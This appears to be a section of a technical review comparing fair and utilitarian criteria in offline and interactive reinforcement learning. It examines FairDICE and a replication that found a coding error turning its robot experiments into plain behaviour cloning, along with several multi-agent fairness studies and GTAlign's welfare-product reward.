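In the two-action problem, the Nash-optimal policy gives up 8.3% of the utilitarian total. Kim and colleagues measured the same kind of loss in larger problems with FairDICE, which learns a weight for each objective from a fixed dataset and then imitates the recorded actions, counting some more heavily than others. They tested it on a maze, random problems and simulated robots. A team that replicated the work in 2026 confirmed the main results for the maze and random problems, but found that a coding error had switched off the weighting of actions in the robot experiments. The published robot scores therefore came from plain behaviour cloning, which imitates all recorded actions equally.

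### Three goals in a maze

The maze has four rooms, three of which contain a goal. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 on that goal's objective and 0 on the other two. The agent chooses to move left, right, up or down, but with probability 0.1 it moves in a different direction. Kim and colleagues recorded 300 trajectories of an agent moving at random and trained two policies on them, one for total reward and one for Nash social welfare. The geometric means in the table are calculated from the reported sums of logarithms.

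| Policy | Total reward | Jain's index | Sum of logarithms | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (the data) | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 | 0.0047 |
| Utilitarian | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 | 0.0031 |
| Nash | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 | 0.0276 |

The Nash policy collects about 5% less total reward than the utilitarian policy, but its score on Jain's index is almost twice as high. The utilitarian policy favours the nearest goal, which brings the best return. Even the random agent scores higher on Nash social welfare than the utilitarian policy, although it collects less than a third as much reward.

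The total, Jain's index and the product are enough to calculate the three objectives' returns, but not to tell which return belongs to which objective. If each row of the table describes a single policy, the utilitarian policy's returns were about 0.068, 0.018 and 0.00002, while the Nash policy's were all close to 0.027. The Nash policy therefore gave the best-served objective 60% less return and the worst-served about a thousand times more. The sum of logarithms rose by 6.6, with the worst-served objective adding 7.0 and the other two together subtracting 0.4.

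### One goal per episode

Kim and colleagues must have computed these scores from average returns. If they had scored each episode separately, a single episode that missed a goal would have made the average sum of logarithms minus infinity. An agent moving at random almost certainly misses a goal in some episodes, yet its score is −16.10. The Nash policy's numbers also fit this reading, since three equal average returns that add up to 0.082 have logarithms that sum to −10.80, close to the reported −10.77.

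In the paper's description, the agent heads for one of the goals and collects its reward on arrival, which suggests that the episode ends there. If so, every successful episode gives a return on one objective and nothing on the other two, so Jain's index is 1/3 and the Nash product is 0 whichever policy the agent follows. The difference between an index of 0.500 and one of 0.996 then comes entirely from how often and how soon the agent reaches each goal over many episodes.

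*AETDICE*, the 2026 follow-up, gives a clearer demonstration. Kim and colleagues trained policies on recorded data for a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers, then observed each for 100 episodes. The policy trained to maximize the Nash social welfare of average returns served only one group per episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. The policy trained to maximize per-episode welfare served both groups in every episode.

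The policy for average returns and the per-episode policy can act differently even when the taxi is in the same place at the same time. In one situation, 25 steps into an episode, the taxi had already served the first group three times. The policy for average returns kept serving that group, while the per-episode policy switched to the other. A third policy, trained for a mixture of the two criteria, chose between the groups at random. In another task, with three goal regions, the policy for average returns earned more on average, but its returns varied much more between episodes.

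The maze result is good evidence that a policy can visit three goals about equally often with little loss of total reward, but it provides no evidence that anyone who depends on a single episode would notice the fairness.

### A thousand random problems

To test more than a single maze, Kim and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems. Each had 50 states and four actions, and every action could lead to any of four next states, with random probabilities. Three randomly chosen states were goals, with rewards assigned as in the maze. The data for each problem were 100 trajectories from a policy that performed halfway between a random policy and an optimal one.

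The experiments varied α from 0 (total reward) through 1 (Nash social welfare) to 1.25, and the data penalty β over 13 values between 0.0001 and 100. Raising α raised Jain's index. Raising β pulled all the policies towards the one that had produced the data, until α made little difference. Very low values of β could also hurt results.

Total reward was highest at α = 0, as expected, but policies with a higher α surprisingly kept a high total over a wide range of β. The paper's explanation is that a concave criterion gives less credit for returns that are already high, which weakens the incentive to seek reward far from the data.

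A difference in scale explains at least part of this more simply. In FairDICE's objective, visit frequencies sum to 1 and a goal gives a reward of at most 1, so no average return can exceed 1. The slope of the alpha-fairness score at a return of R is R^(−α). At a return of 0.03, roughly what the Nash policy achieved in the maze, the slope is 1 under total reward, 33 under Nash social welfare and 80 at α = 1.25. The penalty term is the same for all three. A β of 1 therefore constrains a Nash policy about as much as a β of 0.03 constrains a utilitarian one, and as β rises, the utilitarian policy is the first to revert toward the behavior in the data.

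Comparing the criteria at equal β thus favours the fair policies. Comparing each at its own best β would be better. The same problem affects the maze, where both policies used a β of 0.01. A weaker penalty might have let the utilitarian policy collect more, so fairness could reduce the total there by more than 5%. The reduction is probably still small, since the replication team varied both α and β in the maze and found that a higher α raised the index and only slightly lowered the total.

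Kim and colleagues also checked that FairDICE finds the right weights for the objectives. They multiplied each learned weight by random noise and trained ordinary linear policies with the results, keeping the same data penalty. Nash social welfare was highest with no noise and fell as the noise grew. In the maze, shifting weight towards one particular goal raised the total but lowered both Nash social welfare and Jain's index. This is what the theory predicts, because with a data penalty the best linear policy for the learned weights is also the FairDICE policy.

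### What the replication confirmed

The replication team could not reproduce the maze results at first because the public code left out the small problems. Their own version, with a neural network as the policy, reached a Jain's index of at most 0.86 and a sum of logarithms of −11.3, and only after they replaced the random data with data from a somewhat better policy. They reproduced the result once they received the original code, which stores the policy as a table of probabilities and uses an exact solver for convex problems. The maze results therefore test the criterion and the convex formulation, but provide little evidence of how well a neural network learns such a policy.

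For the random problems, the team found the same trends in all three scores. Fair policies had higher Nash social welfare and a higher Jain's index than the utilitarian policy at almost every β, and they kept their total reward for longer as β rose. Policies with a higher α did better, with 1.25 ahead of 1 and 1 ahead of 0.5, as expected from the difference in scale. The team and the original authors suspected that a higher α helps regularise learning, but the team called this uncertain.

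At low β, the utilitarian policy had an index of about 0.70 in the replication, compared with about 0.80 in the original. It also never matched the fair policies' Nash social welfare, as it had in the original at a β of 0.01. The replication team attributed these discrepancies to small differences in how the two groups generated the random problems. The data may also have differed, since the replication describes a policy that takes the best action half the time and a random one otherwise, and such a policy need not perform halfway between random and optimal. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion about fairness, and if anything, the replication found a larger gap between the fair and utilitarian policies.

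### How FairDICE became plain cloning

The robot experiments used D4MORL, a 2023 benchmark by Baiting Zhu, Meihua Dang and Aditya Grover. It contains recorded movements of simulated robots with several objectives. HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Swimmer earn separate rewards for speed and for saving energy. Hopper earns them for running and jumping, and Ant for moving along each of two perpendicular axes. Another version of Hopper adds saving energy as a third objective. The "expert" recordings come from policies trained for many weightings of the objectives. The "amateur" recordings come from the same policies, with their actions randomly disturbed 35% of the time.

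Kim and colleagues compared FairDICE, which learns its preference weights, with three methods that take them as input. On the two-objective tasks, they tried 30 weight settings for each of these three methods. FairDICE matched or beat the best Nash social welfare that the other methods achieved at any setting, and its returns lay on the Pareto front. These results seemed to strongly support learning the weights automatically.

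The error was in the last step, where the policy learns to imitate the data. The program should multiply each record's weight by the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, then add up the products for all 256 records in the batch. But it stored the weights as a column and the logarithms as a plain list. Numerical software often handles such a mismatch by "broadcasting", which here means multiplying every weight by every logarithm. The sum of all 65,536 products equals the sum of the weights times the sum of the logarithms, so no record counts more than any other.

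If two records have weights 1.5 and 0.5 and logarithms a and b, the correct sum is 1.5a + 0.5b, but the faulty sum is 1.5a + 1.5b + 0.5a + 0.5b, or 2a + 2b. In the running example, where 70% of the records have action A, the corrected program would learn to take A with probability 0.661, while the faulty one would match the data's 0.7.

The replication team identified the mistake in the public code, and the original authors confirmed it in late February 2026. The team trained policies on 12 datasets with seven values of β, from 0.00001 to 10, and ten runs for each value. β made a statistically significant difference on all 12 datasets with the corrected code, but on none with the published code.

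The good scores that the original paper reported over a wide range of β were a clue to the error. β could influence the policy only through the weights, which the error had cancelled, but Kim and colleagues presented the result as robustness. The tendency they described for Nash social welfare to improve as β fell was almost certainly noise, and so was the exception in Swimmer, which they suggested arose because its data were already so good.

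### Why good scores hid the error

Nash social welfare is high when all the returns are high, whatever the reason. In the running example, copying the data, with no fairness mechanism, gives returns of (1.6, 3.1). Their product is 4.96, which is 98% of the best possible product, 5.04. The corrected FairDICE policy reaches 99%. Nobody could detect the error from the 98% score alone.

The robot data also made a balanced policy easy to learn. The replication team suspects that agents trained for most intermediate weightings behave much alike, so that imitating their average already gives a balanced policy. The reward formulas support this explanation, because many of the objectives overlap. For instance, both of Ant's rewards include the same bonus for staying alive and the same penalty for large movements.

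Fairness and total reward may also not conflict in Ant. Suppose the robot can run at speed v in any direction, and its path makes an angle θ with one of the axes. Its two rewards, excluding the terms they share, are proportional to v cos θ and v sin θ. Both their sum and their product are largest at 45 degrees, so a utilitarian policy would run diagonally, as a Nash-optimal one would.

Kim and colleagues' later results for Ant are consistent with this. In *AETDICE*, they scored a FairDICE policy and one trained with equal weights on a new criterion that neither was trained for. This criterion rewards specialising within an episode and balance across episodes. FairDICE scored 13.04 and the equal-weights policy 13.05, a difference well within the variation between runs.

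Cloning also had technical advantages over competing methods. The FairDICE code set the neural network's starting values more carefully and gradually lowered the learning rate during training. The replication team found that the high scores required both, and the older cloning baseline lacked them. On the amateur data, the policy could even outperform the recordings, because during testing the program used the average of the policy's plausible actions. Averaging removes much of the random disturbance that separates amateur from expert data.

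A further experiment shows that these scores depended little on any effort to restore balance. The FairDICE team had argued in a reply to reviewers that their method copes well with unbalanced data. The replication team repeated that test with the published code, which in effect does cloning, and made it harder by removing every trajectory from agents whose preference weights lay between 0.2 and 0.8. This left only trajectories from agents that strongly favoured one objective.

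| Expert data | Trajectories removed | Sum of logarithms before | Sum of logarithms after | Change in geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.6% | 11.83 | 11.35 | −21% |
| Walker2d | 94.3% | 11.20 | 10.97 | −11% |
| Swimmer | 72.5% | 11.67 | 10.75 | −37% |

The logarithms make these losses look smaller than they are, as the last column shows. Still, simply imitating agents that favored some objectives over others kept most of the Nash social welfare on all three robots, so a method can do well on such data without taking fairness into account.

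Errors in implementing FairDICE can also be hard to notice. One line of the published derivation has the wrong sign in front of the welfare term, although the final formula is correct. In small experiments, the replication team found that a program with the wrong sign shrinks the objectives' weights towards zero. All the records then receive nearly the same weight, and the method again reduces to behavior cloning. Two different mistakes therefore produce a policy that scores respectably, whereas most bugs in a learning program make its scores collapse.

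### What the corrected method does

With the error fixed, FairDICE became very sensitive to β on the robot tasks. Most values gave policies worse than cloning. A β of about 0.1 often worked, but the team found no rule for predicting the best value from one dataset to the next. To make a fair comparison, they chose β for each dataset using five training runs, then reported results from five others.

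On most datasets, tuned FairDICE performed about as well as cloning. On HalfCheetah's expert data, it had clearly higher Nash social welfare than the faulty version, and its returns lay on the Pareto front. On some other datasets, such as Hopper, it was no better than the baselines, or worse. Since a large enough β reduces FairDICE to cloning, tuning should ideally at least match cloning, but the team searched only up to a β of 10.

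Having to tune β is a serious drawback in offline learning. The team picked the best β by running the policies in a simulator, but people use offline learning when trials are expensive or dangerous. A hospital can't test seven treatment policies on patients to find the best β. It would have to estimate each policy's returns from the same data used to learn the policies, and errors in those estimates could lead it to choose the wrong β.

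According to the replication team, Kim and colleagues intended to revise the FairDICE code but had not yet done so as of early May 2026. An August 2026 copy of the NeurIPS conference page has no correction notice for the incorrect robot results, and the abstract still describes "strong fairness-aware performance compared to existing baselines". The main text of *AETDICE*, which appeared in June, uses FairDICE as a baseline without mentioning the error.

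### Biased data, a hundred people and a mine cart

The replication team also tried the corrected method on three problems that D4MORL doesn't cover. First they returned to the maze, using data in which 80% of the goal visits went to one goal and 10% to each of the others. Jain's index for these data is about 0.51 if returns are proportional to visits. FairDICE raised the index to between 0.7 and 0.8, while the utilitarian policy kept the data's bias. With balanced data, FairDICE reached about 0.9.

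The difference was much larger in Nash social welfare. At low β, the sum of logarithms was about 10 lower with the biased data, so the geometric mean was about 28 times smaller. The results also varied far more between runs. Some policies probably almost never reached one of the rarer goals, which would bring the product close to zero but could leave Jain's index as high as 2/3. FairDICE can give more weight to the few records that lead to a neglected goal, but it can't supply missing records.

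A second problem, GroupFair, has 100 objectives, one for each person. At each step, the policy chooses one of seven random ways to divide one unit of reward among five groups. Each person has three group memberships, which may repeat a group, and receives a group's share once per membership. Groups that have done better than average so far tend to get better options later, so early inequality compounds over the 500 steps.

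The group sizes limit how much equality can reduce the total reward here. Giving the whole unit to the largest group, which has 74 memberships, adds 74 to the total. Splitting it equally between the groups gives every person 0.6 and adds 60. Perfect equality would thus be 19% lower than the highest conceivable total, although the random options will seldom allow either extreme.

FairDICE came close to a reference policy that always picks the option with the highest product of group shares when it was trained on data from a random policy, but not when the data came from a policy that always favoured the first group. The number of objectives caused no difficulty in itself, which supports the claim that one extra number per objective is enough. Data quality mattered much more, because in a problem where inequality compounds, a biased policy soon moves away from balanced situations and its data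 contain few examples of how to act in them.

The third problem was the mine cart with two kinds of ore and a penalty for fuel use, this time with images as the only input. The table gives the sum of logarithms for the utilitarian and Nash settings, averaged over three runs.

| β | Utilitarian (α = 0) | Nash (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.92 | 4.09 |
| 0.01 | 3.92 | 4.12 |
| 0.1 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
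| 1 | 4.08 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| 100 | 3.93 | 4.05 |

The Nash setting scored higher than the utilitarian one at every β. Its best score was 4.23, against a utilitarian best of 4.08, so its geometric mean was about 5% higher. Each setting had three runs, and both scores had standard deviations of around 0.1, so this result is suggestive at most.

Most of FairDICE's improvement over the recorded data, from 1.24 to 4.23, must come from imitation. At a β of 100, the policies should stay very close to the data, yet they already score about 4. The recordings mix policies with very different priorities, one of which ignored fuel altogether, and their scores varied enormously. Blending them into a single policy apparently removes most of the imbalance between the objectives before any fairness criterion has an effect.

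### Separating the method from the data

A high Nash social welfare shows that a policy does well on all its objectives, which may be enough for someone who only wants to use the policy. It doesn't show that the training method made the policy fair. A high Jain's index is even weaker evidence, because a policy that does equally badly on every objective has an index of 1.

In the maze experiment, the Nash policy had a Jain's index of 0.996. Neither the data nor the training program can account for this, because the random data had an index of 0.710 and the utilitarian policy, trained on the same data by the same program, had 0.500. The robot experiments had no such comparison. Kim and colleagues fixed α at 1 and compared FairDICE with other methods that differed from it in many ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the Nash objective.

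Comparing the Nash policy with a utilitarian one, trained with α set to 0, would have exposed the error. The faulty program discarded the only weights through which α could affect the policy, so the two policies would have come out the same, apart from random variation. Training one policy took Kim and colleagues between 10 and 20 minutes. Identical scores would have been hard to explain on a task where speed conflicts with saving energy, though they would have proved little on a task such as Ant, where one policy may be best by both criteria.

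## How do fair and utilitarian policies compare when learned by interaction?

Unlike FairDICE's robots, a policy that learns by trial and error can't score well just by imitating good recordings. But its score still depends on both the learning method and the criterion, and most of the available experiments change both at once.

### Taxi routes without service

Fan and colleagues made an early comparison in two simulated worlds. In the taxi world, each objective is a route, and the taxi earns reward on it by delivering that route's passengers. Passengers never run out, but the taxi carries only one at a time. The other world is the one with gold, gems and swords, which appear and vanish at random. Each episode lasted 10,000 steps, and the scores were averages over 50 runs. They compared Welfare Q-learning, which takes accumulated reward into account when choosing actions, with three alternatives:

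- linear weighting, using whichever weights gave the highest Nash social welfare in a search
- the table of estimates from Welfare Q-learning, but with choices that ignore accumulated reward
- a rotation among policies that each maximise one objective, switching after a fixed number of steps.

In the taxi world, linear weighting had the highest total reward and the lowest Nash social welfare. It favoured the routes with the shortest trips, and no choice of weights produced reward on every route. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash social welfare and the second-highest total reward. Ignoring accumulated reward lowered both scores. A taxi without memory has to drive a long loop to serve every route, while one with memory can repeat a single route for a while before moving on.

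The rotation came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, where the best interval was 227 steps, or about 44 turns per episode. It did worse on Nash social welfare when collecting resources, because during a turn for collecting gold, the agent walks past a gem next to it.

These results don't show how much optimizing for fairness reduces total reward. Fan and colleagues tuned the linear weights for Nash social welfare, so none of the four methods was optimized for total reward. A well-trained utilitarian policy would have collected at least as much total reward as the linear one, and perhaps a lot more.

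### Choosing settings in Clean Up

Mohamed and colleagues used the two criteria to choose between trained groups of agents, not to train them. In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, which earns no reward. Each agent learns separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. Five selfish agents rarely cleaned and together harvested only 248 apples per episode.

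To encourage cooperation, the researchers gave the agents social preferences. One of these, inequity aversion, reduces an agent's reward when it is ahead of the others and can also reduce it when it is behind. Some agents saw the others' true rewards, while other agents estimated them from what they would have earned themselves in the same situation. The study's main question was whether such estimates are good enough.

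With five agents, Mohamed and colleagues trained each of 108 candidate settings with three random seeds. They scored each setting by its mean result minus one standard deviation, once for total return and once for Nash social welfare. They then retrained the chosen settings from scratch with eight new seeds, so a lucky tuning run could not inflate the final results.

| Number of agents | Setting chosen for | Apples harvested | Nash social welfare | Lowest return |
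|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Total return | 1,010 | 62 | 0 |
| 3 | Nash social welfare | 768 | 246 | 173 |
| 5 | Total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| 5 | Nash social welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| 7 | Total return | 2,609 | 80 | 0 |
| 7 | Nash social welfare | 1,953 | 199 | 34 |

With seven agents, several methods had a setting chosen for total return, and the table shows the most productive one. Nash social welfare is above zero even where the lowest return is 0, because the formula adds 1 to every return before multiplying them.

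With five agents, the group chosen by Nash social welfare harvested only 3.7% fewer apples than the group chosen for total return, and its poorest agent got 252 instead of 5. The agents in the Nash group were averse to inequity and estimated each other's rewards. The two lowest earners in that group did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 86% in the group chosen for total return. An equal split would be 40%.

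The small loss with five agents is probably a fluke, since the losses were 24% with three agents and 25% with seven. The total of 1,405 apples also has a wide 95% interval, ±316 apples. Another setting of the same method, which had looked worse for total return during tuning, harvested 1,710 apples with the new seeds, although its interval was even wider. The fair group's loss is 21% compared with that setting.

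### Fixed roles and taking turns

Despite the loss of a quarter, fairness on average is compatible with a large harvest in this game. The agents are interchangeable, since they earn the same rewards and each sees the map from its own position. Shuffling the trained policies among the agents before every episode would therefore make their average returns equal without changing the total. In the seven-agent group, the 2,609 apples would come to 373 per agent, and Nash social welfare would rise from 80 to 373. Nash social welfare is low without shuffling because each learner settles into one role, as an eater or a cleaner, and keeps it.

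Shuffling requires control over all the agents, and single episodes would still be unequal. Mohamed and colleagues used Escape Room to test whether agents can share an undesirable role without central control. In this game, three of five agents must pull a lever so that the other two can leave. Without further help, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, and the total was 17.

The researchers then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced the gains of any agent that had been ahead. With this record, inequity-averse agents shared the lever role on all eight seeds. The lowest average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total fell by 23%, to 13.1.

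The agents lost reward because they shared the role by chance instead of taking turns in order. On the first step, each agent pulled the lever with probability 0.35. If they choose independently, exactly three of the five pull it with probability

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18,

and the observed frequency was also 0.18. In similar tests with purely benevolent agents, more accurate records of past returns changed little. What the agents lacked was a way to agree on whose turn it was. With perfect turns they would have kept the full total of 17.

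### Equal but poor

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back faster where more apples remain. Selfish agents stripped the patches early and harvested 211 apples in total, about 30 each. The most productive setting raised the total to 744, but its poorest agent averaged only 3.

For three of the methods that estimate other agents' rewards, choosing a setting by Nash social welfare led back to roughly the selfish result. One of them gives each agent a fixed mix of concern for itself and for others:

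| Setting chosen for | Apples harvested | Nash social welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 280 | 18.7 | 3.5 |
| Nash social welfare | 214 | 30.4 | 26.5 |

Mohamed and colleagues call this "the failure mode of the metric", because the agents become equal by producing less. Nash social welfare always rises when one agent gains and nobody loses, but it can favour the less productive setting here because the lowest return fell as the total rose from 214 apples to 280. The average return rose from about 31 to 40, while the lowest fell from 26.5 to 3.5. An equal division of the 280 apples would have scored 40, more than either setting, but none of the trained groups divided them that way. The rule for choosing settings also subtracted a standard deviation, which favoured the selfish result because it hardly varied between runs.

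This is a failure for someone looking for agents that cooperate, who learns nothing from a group that behaves selfishly. But anyone who cares about how each agent fares has a good reason to prefer the 214 apples, since the poorest agent gets more than seven times as much.

Choosing by Nash social welfare would also have led to a better setting if the list of candidates had been longer. Mohamed and colleagues ran a control in which agents ignored each other and only the scale of their own reward changed. These agents harvested 302 apples, with a Nash social welfare of 42 and a lowest return of 31, all higher than for the ordinary selfish agents. Their Nash social welfare was the highest of any learner in this game, so the researchers warn against treating a high score as evidence that agents care about each other.

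### Gaps between groups

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure fairness between groups instead of individuals. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, they add a penalty to PPO for the difference between two groups' average rewards. One part of the penalty uses rewards already received and the other uses predicted future rewards. They tested 25 combinations of weights for the two parts, including zero for both, which is ordinary PPO.

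In a berry-growing game, half of the agents could move only every second turn. The versions of Fair-PPO with the smallest gap between slow and fast agents spent more time ripening berries, which helps others, and less time eating them. They also collected less reward on average than PPO. An older method, FEN, had the smallest gap of all, but its agents ate the berries until they ran out. Its average rewards were very low, and inequality between individuals, measured by the Gini index, was high. The gap can be small despite this inequality because it compares only the averages of the two groups.

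La Malfa and colleagues also simulated a hospital where three learning agents assign patients to wards, escorts to patients and doctors to wards. Patients with a physical impairment need an escort. The table includes SOTO, which combines a self-interested policy with one trained for alpha-fairness. Alpha is set to 1 here, the value that corresponds to Nash social welfare.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between groups | Patients sent to the wrong ward |
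|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 56% |
| Fair-PPO, mild version | 105.8 | 6.62 | 57% |
| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 68.7 | 5.31 | 52% |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 51% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces efficiency. Within Fair-PPO, narrowing the gap by 22% meant treating 35% fewer patients. But SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, the utilitarian baseline. PPO sent over half of its patients to the wrong ward, so it is a poor baseline for measuring how much fairness reduces efficiency.

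The reward gap is also hard to compare across methods because it is an absolute difference. If rewards grow in proportion to the number of patients treated, the gap per 100 patients is 6.4 for PPO, 7.7 for the Fair-PPO version with the smallest gap, and 3.8 for SOTO. Under that assumption, SOTO, which uses the Nash criterion, did best on both measures, but the experiment doesn't show whether the criterion or the rest of SOTO was responsible.

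### Steering a trained policy

In their work on run-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues start from a policy trained for total reward and adjust its choices while it is running. A separate network estimates how much each action would add to welfare, given the rewards accumulated so far. The new probability of action a is proportional to

π(a) × exp(λ × q(a)),

where π(a) is the old probability, q(a) is the welfare estimate and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the policy takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the second has a welfare estimate one unit higher. With λ = 2, the probability of the second action rises from 0.1 to about 0.45.

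The welfare function is generalised Gini welfare, which gives the lowest return the largest weight. Siddique and colleagues compared steered policies with ordinary ones and with policies trained from the start to maximise this welfare. The table shows their results for PPO in two tasks, one with four crops to harvest and one with three resources spread over four rooms.

| Task | Policy | Total reward | Lowest return | Highest return |
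|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | Ordinary | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Crops | Steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Crops | Trained for welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| Four rooms | Ordinary | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms | Steered | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms | Trained for welfare | 280 | 57 | 146 |

Steering raised the total reward by 15% in the crop task, which Siddique and colleagues present as fairness without a loss of efficiency. But steering could not have raised the total if the ordinary policy had already maximized it. That policy must have been stuck on one crop, and steering made it collect some reward from others. The worst-served crop still brought almost no reward. Jain's index, calculated from these averages, is about 0.25 for the ordinary policy, 0.3 for the steered one and 0.8 for the policy trained for welfare.

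Siddique and colleagues report a coefficient of variation instead of Jain's index, and the usual conversion between the two doesn't work for their figures. When one of four crops gives all the reward, the coefficient should be √3, or about 1.73. Theirs is close to 1, so they must have rescaled it.

Training for welfare reduced the total by 31% in the crop task but by only 3% in the four rooms. The learning method mattered as much as the task. With A2C, another standard method, the crop policy trained for welfare left the worst-served crop with a return of 0.00. Someone who used only A2C might have concluded that the welfare function doesn't work.

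Steering did better in a third task, managing sea otters and the abalone they eat. The steered policies kept the smaller population higher than either the ordinary policies or those trained for welfare did. A small shift in the choice of actions may be enough to restore balance here because there are only two objectives and one species preys on the other.

Siddique and colleagues also train their network on a different criterion from the one they favour in theory. They favour the welfare of average returns, but their network learns from the change in welfare at each step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the welfare of that episode's final returns, so averaging over episodes gives average per-episode welfare, the criterion they reject. Their proof treats the two criteria as equal, but they differ when returns vary between episodes.

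In their work on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train one network to produce a set of policies for users to choose from afterwards. During training, they apply generalised Gini welfare for many preference weights. They report fairer solutions than existing methods in three tasks. They measure evenness by the coefficient of variation, which ranks return vectors in the opposite order to Jain's index.

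They also prove that the fair policies belong to the convex coverage set, which contains every policy that is best for some linear weights. In the two-action problem, generalised Gini welfare with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is highest at x = 0.4, where both returns are 2.2. That policy is in the set only because every policy ties at linear weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so a search over weights can still miss it, just as it can miss the Nash-optimal policy. One of the new methods learns random policies, so it can reach the mixture.

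### Searching for unfair episodes

Average scores can hide rare episodes in which one agent does very badly. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for such episodes in teams trained for total reward. It counts an episode as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' returns is at or below a threshold. The search favours episodes with a low index, episodes that a learned model predicts will be unfair, and episodes in which the policy was nearly undecided between actions. It then creates variants of these episodes and repeats, up to a limit of 18,000 episodes.

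Across three environments and two training methods, FairTest found on average about 3.2 times as many failures as the strongest competing test. Because FairTest deliberately searches for the worst episodes, this number measures the quality of the search, not how often the teams are unfair in normal use. Wang and Xie did not compare these teams with teams trained for fairness, although FairTest could be used to do so.

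The result of such a test depends on how the reward is defined. In one of the environments, three predators chase a prey, and each predator's reward at every step is minus its distance from the prey. All the returns are therefore negative, and Jain's index measures how evenly the losses are spread. Suppose the returns are (−1, −1, −4) in a close chase and (−101, −101, −104) in a hopeless one. The gaps between predators are the same, but the index is 0.67 for the close chase and more than 0.999 for the hopeless one. With a threshold of 0.7, the test would flag only the close chase, even though every predator does better in it.

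### A product of user and model welfare

GTAlign (2025), a method for training language models as AI assistants, uses the geometric mean of user welfare and model welfare as its reward, which is the square root of their product. The two welfare scores measure how well an answer serves the user and how well it serves the model.

With scores between 0 and 1, answers that score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same sum, but their geometric means are 0.3 and 0.5. When user welfare is 0.1 and model welfare is 0.9, a small gain for the user raises the geometric mean nine times as much as an equal gain for the model. A sum would reward both gains equally, so training could keep improving whichever score was easier to raise.

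If each answer is scored separately, the criterion is average per-episode welfare, with each answer as one episode. An answer that is useless to the user scores zero, however well other answers serve the user. This suits an assistant, because the next good answer may go to a different person.

The product also removes the need to set an exchange rate between the two scores, because multiplying all the model's scores by ten doesn't change how the answers rank. But it gives both scores the same exponent, which is hard to justify when the model is built to serve the user. A designer who gives the user priority could raise the user's score to a higher power.
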